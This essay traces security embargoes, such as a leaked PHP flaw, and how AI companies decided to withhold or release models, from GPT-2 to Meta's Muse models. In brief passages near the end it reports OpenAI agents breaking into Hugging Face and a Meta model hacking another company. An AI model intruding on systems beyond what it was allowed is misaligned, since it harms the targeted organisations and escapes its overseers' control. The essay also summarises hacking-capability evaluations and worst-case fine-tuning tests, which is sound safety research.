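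Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the embargo had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. He also credited luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By 4 November, Ferreira (2026) was reporting in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new attack combining flaws was severely damaging servers.

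The embargo therefore seems to have given site owners time, but only those with up-to-date sites could use it. PHP issued official patches only for versions 8.2 and later, though its team helped others adapt the fix for some older versions. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A disclosure deadline of 45 or 90 days makes little difference to the owners of those systems.

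### Embargoes before AI

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, thinks the PHP episode was an old problem "with AI sprinkles on top". In 2008, while at Microsoft, she helped Dan Kaminsky gather the companies needed to fix a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. They designed the patches to make the flaw hard to identify from them, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public. A security company accidentally published the details thirteen days after the patches shipped.

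Her main explanation is the number of people involved, since every extra finder joins an embargo that can never include everyone. A simple calculation supports her. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, an embargo between two parties fails about 2 per cent of the time, and one with 100 parties about 63 per cent. Adding three more finders raises the risk only to about 64 per cent. On these assumptions, the long list of distributors put the PHP secret at far greater risk than the few extra finders did. Leaks such as a careless forum post or a video published by mistake also didn't require AI.

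In 2008, Kaminsky's secret came out almost two weeks after the patch became available, but the PHP flaw came out while distributors were still preparing their patches. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Chainguard's staff, for example, had heard only that something was coming in PHP, and they found the flaw the same night by giving an AI model a basic prompt.

That is a problem for Project Zero's 2025 trial, which deliberately publishes hints of this kind. Its notices reveal less, since they do not indicate that a flaw is exceptionally serious or that a patch is days away. Chainguard might also have found the PHP flaw without any hint, as OpenAI and Calif had. But the case for the trial's safety rested on the belief that naming a product would not materially help anyone find the flaw, and Chainguard's discovery one night in October is good reason to doubt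 that.

The PHP embargo held for about two months, even though many companies spent weeks preparing for the release, and failed only in the last few days. A large embargo can work for a while. But if every extra participant adds to the risk of a leak, maintainers should tell each company no earlier than it needs to prepare its update. They could also agree with everyone beforehand on what evidence would justify an early release and who decides. Even then, they would need to be ready to publish within hours, because Kim's embargo on the Linux flaw was meant to last only five days and failed on the first day.

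## Predicted misuse: limited releases of AI models

The PHP team kept quiet about a flaw that intruders could already have used. AI companies have also withheld models because they feared misuse that had not yet happened. The best-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full nine months later.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and the model writes by doing this repeatedly. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, compared with 117 million for OpenAI's previous model. When staff gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story about a biologist from the University of La Paz. It often needed several attempts to produce text this coherent. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman,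 Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, listed help with prose, poetry and programming among the benefits of such models, but warned that their flexibility also made misuse easier.

On 14 February OpenAI published a paper, some code and the smallest of four versions of the model, but withheld the three larger ones and the training data. It said people might use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", cited its charter's warning that it would publish less, and called the decision an experiment. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no date for releasing the rest, so by the definition used earlier the decision was a reversal of OpenAI's practice and not just a delay. In May, according to Shevlane, the company began calling its approach "staged release", meaning it would release larger versions one at a time and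 look for misuse in between.

| Month in 2019 | Version OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The makers of Grover, the fake-news generator, publish its training code and smaller versions |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student, says he has copied the full GPT-2 and plans to release it |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University release their copy of the full model |
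| September | | Salesforce releases a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and Grover's makers release their largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

### Why OpenAI held it back

Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, about the decision. Staff tried out the model during 2018, and some compared it to deepfakes, but for text. People told Cameron not to release it before the US elections that November. A month or two later, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He posted samples for his colleagues without picking out the best ones, and they grew more worried.

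Cameron also described the decision as symbolic. He expected AI to improve so fast that withholding some models would be very important within five years, and he wanted researchers to get used to the idea before then. The announcement did mention this motive, saying that the field would eventually have to consider what to publish.

A third consideration was Google, whose researchers wrote in a January 2019 post that a related system might one day generate long, realistic articles. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the debate before it did. Google's post is therefore the most likely reason for OpenAI's timing, although the worry about misuse had begun months earlier.

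Many researchers were unconvinced by OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Progress in the field usually comes in small steps, and one critic joked that GPT-2 had apparently become dangerous by improving a standard score by 0.8. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can justify withholding a model only by saying that the model can do something new. Researchers also earn credit for novelty, so they heard the warning as a boast.

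### The people who copied it

A staged release delays misuse only if everyone else who can build the model also waits. Shevlane estimates that the computing needed to build a copy costs between $25,000 and $50,000, and anyone could collect similar training text from the internet.

Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2 and meant to publish it because he thought OpenAI was hoarding information. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, described to him how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 would do little harm but that the field needed a custom of letting cautious laboratories take their time. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker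 than GPT-2.

Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought secrecy was the greater danger because researchers could not develop defences against a model they could not study. When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the largest version of Grover. The Brown students and the Salesforce team released their models without consulting OpenAI's policy staff. Salesforce's model was easier to direct than GPT-2 because users could choose a style, such as that of an online conspiracy forum.

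Commercial competition helped the copiers. Leahy had almost given up when Google offered him free use of its chips. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Google also gave the Brown students free computing. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, thought Google wanted researchers to publish work showing how well its hardware ran large models.

Other groups followed OpenAI's example. In August, OpenAI reported that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The Brown students released one that month. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

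### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI used the time to commission research, and gave four universities and institutes access to the full model before the public had it. A Cornell team found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In later tests, the two largest versions scored 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. In November OpenAI said that this small difference had made it more willing to release the largest version.

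Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of the model to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had tried to or would find it worth the effort.

Detection was less encouraging. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9 per cent accuracy or better. The difference matters because people write most text. If one post in 100 came from a machine, and a detector correctly classified 95 per cent of both human and machine posts, people would have written about five in every six posts it flagged.

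OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and said it was completing its original plan to give other developers an example of a full staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the copies already in circulation had contributed to the decision, so the release is weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped worrying about misuse.

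### False alarm or cheap caution

Critics in 2019 called the danger overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets, but most academics could not examine it, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Even Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped make Grover and held back its largest version, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

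OpenAI later moved closer to its critics. In March 2025 it wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, accused it of rewriting history. He said no part of the decision had assumed a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in stages and sharing the lessons was "100% consistent" with the gradual deployment OpenAI now recommended. He feared the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution.

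Shevlane's interviews, conducted years before this dispute, mostly support Brundage. Cameron did see GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous systems, as OpenAI now says, but he described rapid, accelerating progress, not a sudden jump. The staff had also worried about immediate uses such as election propaganda. But Brundage was defending his own work, and participants may remember a decision as more orderly than it was.

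OpenAI could have meant its warning sincerely and still welcomed the publicity. Internal messages from late 2018 and early 2019 would help show which mattered more. If staff planned the press coverage before discussing misuse, or privately dismissed the risk, the warning was probably promotional. It would also help to know what findings would have made OpenAI stop the release. In August 2019 it said that misuse or a partner's results could change its plan, but it gave no threshold.

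The partners could have done most of their studies after a full release, but the delay let them advise OpenAI before it decided whether to release the full model, and the Cornell scores did influence that decision. The delay also let OpenAI look for misuse of the smaller versions, though this would have been useful only if it had a good chance of noticing any. Most outside researchers had to wait up to nine months for the full model, or use a copy. On this evidence, the caution did fairly little harm and produced a modest amount of information about a danger that OpenAI had probably overestimated.

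### Testing the worst case first

OpenAI next released the weights of a language model in August 2025. Before publishing the model, gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and another on hacking challenges, to make each as dangerous as they could. OpenAI reported that both performed worse than o3, a closed model that it had already rated below its "High" risk level in those fields. The biology version may have been slightly better than other open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would not add much to what attackers could already download.

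This kind of test suits open weights better than watching for misuse does, because the developer gets the results while it can still withhold the weights. It also accounts for users' ability to remove a model's safeguards. But OpenAI's staff could try only the methods they knew in 2025, and attackers can apply methods developed later to the same weights.

### Limiting hacking ability

Anthropic restricted access more tightly in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Its announcement warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The podcast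 host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

Project Glasswing departed from Anthropic's usual practice of selling general access to its new models. It did not reverse an open-weight promise, because Anthropic had never made one and had always kept the weights of its Claude models private. The project is closer to coordinated disclosure, except that defenders received a tool for finding flaws instead of a report of a particular flaw.

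Anthropic later gave the public access to other powerful models, including Claude Fable 5 by June. In October its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 on an index of hacking ability, above Mythos Preview's 165, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Better safeguards, repaired software or competition could justify the wider access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already scored 162 in April, and restricting one company's model protects little if another sells a similar one. The scores alone do not show which reason was decisive.

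The Chinese company Moonshot AI wanted to release the weights of its new model, so it tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had found that the model's hacking ability grew with further training, partly because the general training data included security material. It removed such material from that data and from the later trial-and-error stage of training, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

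It measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The figures for the other models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

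| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The comparison also leaves out what an attacker could achieve by training the released model on the missing material, which OpenAI's worst-case test was designed to measure. However, because DeepSeek's model scored higher, K3.1 Pro probably gave attackers little they could not already download.

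Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. This standard limits what one release adds, but if closed models keep improving, it would eventually allow a company to publish a model of any strength. Several companies following it could keep raising the level of hacking ability available to everyone.

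Government pressure may also explain Moonshot's caution. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But Moonshot must have removed the material during training, so it probably decided to do so before the proposal appeared, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

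### How much time withholding buys

Keeping a model's weights private can delay attackers who want their own copy only until someone else releases an equally capable open model. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between an open model's release and the first time a public closed model had reached the same overall score. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the lag on its own index of general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models could complete. Two other estimates, one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one from Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), cover only hacking. Both concern models in the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai.

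| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall score, Amazon's Ergo, on 1 December | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
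| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag grows until someone releases a better open model, which is why Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. Kimi may have been further behind in hacking than it was overall, because Moonshot had removed the security material. All the figures count from the closed models' public releases, but the companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before.

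For hacking, withholding a model seems to delay public access to similar abilities by roughly half a year, about the same delay as for GPT-2. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months, so the delay may be getting shorter. Lambert thought that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out within about five months of the Mythos announcement, had matched Mythos's hacking ability. On Mantell and Stewart's index, GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower, at 160 to Mythos's 165, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

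Keeping the weights private may not fully protect a model's abilities either. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he was right, selling access to a model can shorten the lag even if its weights stay private. Restricting access to a few trusted organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would protect a model's abilities better.

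### Whether the predicted harm came

The hacking ability was real. AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. Open models were weaker but improving. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, though still significantly behind the strongest American models. In a later government test, models had to break into a simulated company network and steal its data. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, TechInformed reported.

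Developers of the Firefox browser publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000, and one could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a malicious website. This extends Anand's experiment with React from closed models to ones that anybody can run without supervision. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and finding the flaw is only one stage of a crime.

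There is much less evidence of actual harm from open weights. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. The PHP flaws and a series of other serious disclosures followed. At the end of the month Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive repairs ahead.

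The disclosures do not show that open weights were responsible. The companies that reported the PHP flaws, for example, were trying to get them fixed. But we may never know how often attackers use open models, because a person who runs one on a private machine leaves no record with its developer.

Lambert's comparison also doesn't account for the months defenders spent using Mythos Preview and other closed models before GLM-5.3 came out. By then, attackers with the open model faced better-protected software. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the same ability before defenders made those improvements. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore good evidence against a sudden disaster in September, but they cannot show that the delay was unnecessary.

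Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities as open weights, called this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Hugging Face has many AI engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would cope. An open model would help a hospital mainly if the hospital's software suppliers used it to find flaws and the hospital installed their patches.

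## Competition and revenue: how AI companies opened and closed their models

OpenAI cited misuse when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and both misuse and money when it withheld GPT-3 the next year. AI companies have since opened and closed their models under two commercial pressures that require different kinds of secrecy. A company that wants to earn money from a model must stop people from running it for free, so it keeps the weights private, but it can still publish a paper on how it built the model. A company that fears imitation must withhold that explanation too, because a rival with enough computing power could use it to build something similar.

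### OpenAI's reasons for GPT-3 and GPT-4

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's design, size (175 billion parameters) and sources of training text. The next month it began offering approved customers access through a programming interface, but did not release the weights. Besides citing revenue and misuse, as described earlier, it argued that few people could afford to run such a large model themselves. That September Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other groups could still learn from the paper, and in July 2022 the BigScience project released BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download.

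OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included test results and a long account of the model's dangers, but left out its size, training data, training method and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons.

One test described earlier, whether a restriction fits the reason given for it, reveals little about GPT-3, because a company has to keep the weights private both to sell access and to control misuse. The test reveals more about GPT-4. Knowing how many parameters a model has is of almost no use to a fraudster, who cannot afford to train one, so the missing details would have helped only a well-funded developer. Alexander's 2015 argument still gives a safety reason for withholding them, since a careless laboratory might use a careful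 one's findings to catch up. But the laboratories denied this information were also OpenAI's competitors, so the restriction served both safety and commercial purposes.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. His answer is good evidence that competition mattered more, because he had reason to stress safety, the more respectable motive. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) quotes his prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

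Meta's openness about LLaMA supports the same conclusion. Three weeks before GPT-4 came out, Meta, which had no AI model to sell, published the LLaMA models' sizes, training data and training details. But LLaMA was also much weaker than GPT-4, so Meta may have had less to worry about.

The last test is whether the restriction ended when its reasons did. By July 2023 anyone could download Llama 2, which outperformed GPT-3, so withholding GPT-3's weights no longer did much to hinder criminals. The commercial reason largely disappeared in January 2024, when OpenAI stopped selling the original GPT-3 models. Yet the weights were still private in August 2025, when OpenAI released what it described as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Neither of its main reasons explains that last year and a half of secrecy, which may instead reflect habit or a reluctance to let outsiders examine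 an old product.

Both reasons were probably real in 2020. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before letting them launch products based on GPT-3, which must have cost it some sales. Competition is the better explanation for the details missing from the GPT-4 report.

### Google's slower papers

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design on which OpenAI's GPT models are based, and described it in a 2017 paper that competitors could use. In February 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had succeeded, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to *The Washington Post*.

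In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported further restrictions on publishing at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with current and former researchers. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. Some said it had become reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

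A six-month wait before publication is only a delay, in the terms used earlier, and competition explains it much better than concern about misuse does. A six-month head start can matter a great deal to a company launching a product, but a method that would help criminals is usually still dangerous after that time. Suppressing an unflattering result is more serious, because the result would remain unwelcome however long the company waited. If the researchers' accounts are accurate, Google DeepMind reversed part of its earlier practice, though it kept publishing a large amount of other work.

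### Meta from LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta moved the other way at first. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and let approved researchers and officials apply for the weights. Somebody leaked them on 3 March. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Björkegren recounts these events but does not claim that the leak caused the change. The leak at least made secrecy less valuable, since developers were already building on the first model, and it showed how many of them wanted to.

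Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 was a turning point for the company, according to Fortune (2024). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use. By summer 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched or beat closed rivals on several tests.

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an unusually full explanation of why a company would give away something so expensive. He hoped that open models would become the industry standard, as some open software has, so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's platform. He had in mind Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can offer on iPhones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that he thought the models would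 have to be open "generation after generation" to become that standard. He also argued that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away one model, because competitors were close behind or ahead, and that its business did not depend on selling access to models. For the public, he argued, openness would prevent a few companies from holding too much power and would make AI safer.

### The closure of Muse Spark

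A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg qualified this position. He wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might share less. Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough change in AI's abilities might make openness unsafe.

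Meta was rebuilding its AI work at the time. Critics had accused it of letting test answers into the training data for Llama 4. Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, made that company's co-founder its chief AI officer and offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. In April 2026 the new team released its first model, Muse Spark. People could use it free in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try a programming interface. Meta did not release the weights but said it hoped to open later versions.

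This was a reversal, because Meta had released its main language models openly since 2023 and Zuckerberg had publicly explained why it needed to continue. He had warned that Meta might change the policy for safety reasons, but he hadn't mentioned commercial ones. OpenAI's charter didn't mention commercial reasons for a change either.

Safety explains the closure poorly. Muse Spark was far from superintelligence and ranked fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, with 52 points against 57 for the two leaders. It was weaker still at coding and at carrying out long tasks independently, the skills that matter most for hacking. Competition is a more likely reason, because the interface for partners put Meta in a position to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

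### Meta reopens

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, describes its licence as "permissive". In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model, "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He gave Meta's independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases.

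Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger model nine weeks later. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta had given the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and reported that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others cannot.

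The table compares Zuckerberg's 2024 arguments with Meta's circumstances at each later point.

| Argument in July 2024 | July 2025 | April 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta does not live by selling access to models | Still true | Mostly true, but partners were trying a programming interface | Advertising still paid for Meta's computing, but Meta also had a Model API |
| Giving one model away costs little, because rivals have others as good | Strong, since Llama 4 had disappointed | Strong, since three rival models scored higher | Still strong |
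| Open models can become the standard and free Meta from rivals' platforms | Less certain, as DeepSeek and Alibaba had popular open models | Weaker, as Meta's newest model was closed | Weaker, as Chinese companies led in open weights |
| Openness keeps power from concentrating | Zuckerberg repeated it | Nothing had weakened it | It was the main theme of his essay |
| Openness makes AI safer | Zuckerberg added his warning | No clear change | In doubt after a Meta model hacked another company |

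Only the argument about revenue changed in a way that helps explain the closure, and that change was small. PPC Land reported that Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026, so sales of model access could hardly have mattered much to it yet. The company may have been thinking of future revenue, since it had just spent heavily on the new team.

Zuckerberg's own account suggests another explanation, that the closure was a pause during a reorganization. He wrote that Meta would "soon" resume open releases now that its superintelligence laboratory was running, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. A pause would explain why Meta said from the start that it hoped to reopen, but not why it was offering the closed model to business partners in the meantime. Internal discussions from early 2026 would help decide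 between the two explanations.

The timing of the reopening also counts against safety as the main influence. Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If Meta's policy had depended mainly on safety, the hack would have given it a good excuse to wait. But Meta had a competitive reason to go ahead, because businesses were growing wary of their AI bills and Chinese companies led in the cheaper, open models (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). Zuckerberg also wanted the US government to change policies that he thought held American open models back.

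Apple's control over iPhones, which Zuckerberg had given as a "major reason" for openness in 2024, had meanwhile become a less prominent concern. Apple still had that control, but it no longer kept the two companies from promoting a product that suited both. Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to run on a pair of Apple's desktop computers and advertised the result.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI's return to open weights

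The clearest case of competition producing openness began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and it scored about as well on many tests. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions, along with a paper on its training method. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had thought.

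On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority. In the same session he said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. Two months later he announced plans for an open model, and in August, after the worst-case tests described earlier, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version.

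DeepSeek's release of R1 very likely triggered the change. OpenAI had not opened a language model in more than five years, and Altman changed his position eleven days after R1 came out. He admitted that colleagues disagreed, which makes the remark sound like a real opinion rather than a prepared announcement. But the new policy was narrow. With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave away models of a kind that customers could already get free from others. It kept its best models, which had no free equivalent, closed and went on selling access to them. It launched one of these, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss.

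DeepSeek had its own reasons to release its models openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that an open release attracts attention from investors and potential staff. Chinese start-ups are also short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve millions of users while training the next model. When other companies run the model on their own hardware, the developer gains influence without needing those chips.

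### How bond investors reacted

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, examined whether financial markets respond differently to open and closed models. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi had found that long-term interest rates on US government debt fell around the release of leading models, nearly all closed. Björkegren added open models to the sample, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

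He looked at the yield of a bond, the annual return it offers at its current price, during the 15 trading days before and after each release. Because the periods often overlapped, he modelled the change in yield on each day as

Δy = μ + A + B + ε

where μ is the average daily drift, A is the effect of any open releases within 15 trading days, B is the effect of any closed ones, and ε is everything else. The effects can differ for each day of the period. Adding them up gives the total movement around a typical release.

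The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When all the releases were grouped together, these movements roughly cancelled out. Corporate bond yields moved similarly, and yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions but by less. The gap between open and closed releases was also unusually large compared with the gaps Björkegren found when he divided the same dates at random 5,000 times. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests he could not distinguish it from the general trend.

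He checked whether something other than openness might explain the pattern. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the best available model made a consistent difference, and among open models it did not matter whether the developer was Chinese.

Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise interest rates, whereas the large technology companies that benefit from closed models can pay for investment from their own funds. Investors might also expect faster growth, or greater danger, from open models. The data cannot separate these explanations. His method also assumes that companies do not choose release dates for reasons related to the bond market.

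These effects are large enough to treat with caution. If every movement were permanent, the 24 closed releases would have lowered 30-year yields by more than 3 percentage points in total, and the 23 open releases would have raised them by about 3. Those are very large effects for product launches, given that long-term yields averaged roughly 4.25 per cent. Some of the movement probably reflects other news or fades after the 15 days.

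Share prices would be better evidence of whether openness hurts the companies that sell closed models. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences could be due to chance, and some disappeared when Björkegren included data from 2025. Nvidia's fall after R1 is therefore weak evidence of how share prices usually react to open releases.

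### Do companies open when behind and close when ahead?

A common explanation of these decisions is that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. A company with an inferior model cannot charge much for it, so it loses little by giving it away and may win users from the leader. If the leader released its own model, it would be giving away the product its customers pay for.

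Four companies' recent releases provide a test.

| Release | Position at the time | Weights | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Behind closed rivals | Open | Yes |
| Largest Llama 3 model, July 2024 | About level with closed rivals on several tests | Open | Unclear |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Fourth on a general index | Closed | No |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Behind the best closed and Chinese open models | Open | Yes |
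| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Behind the best closed models | Open | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | First on 4 of the 16 tests its maker published | Closed | No |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Behind the best closed models | Open | Yes |

The models' rankings depend on who tests them. On a test of command-line work, Mistral reported 41 per cent for Large 4, but Amazon reported 30.1 per cent. The table's clearer verdicts are based on larger differences than this. For example, Amazon (2026) reported that on its own software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 and Muse Spark Open 28.1, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

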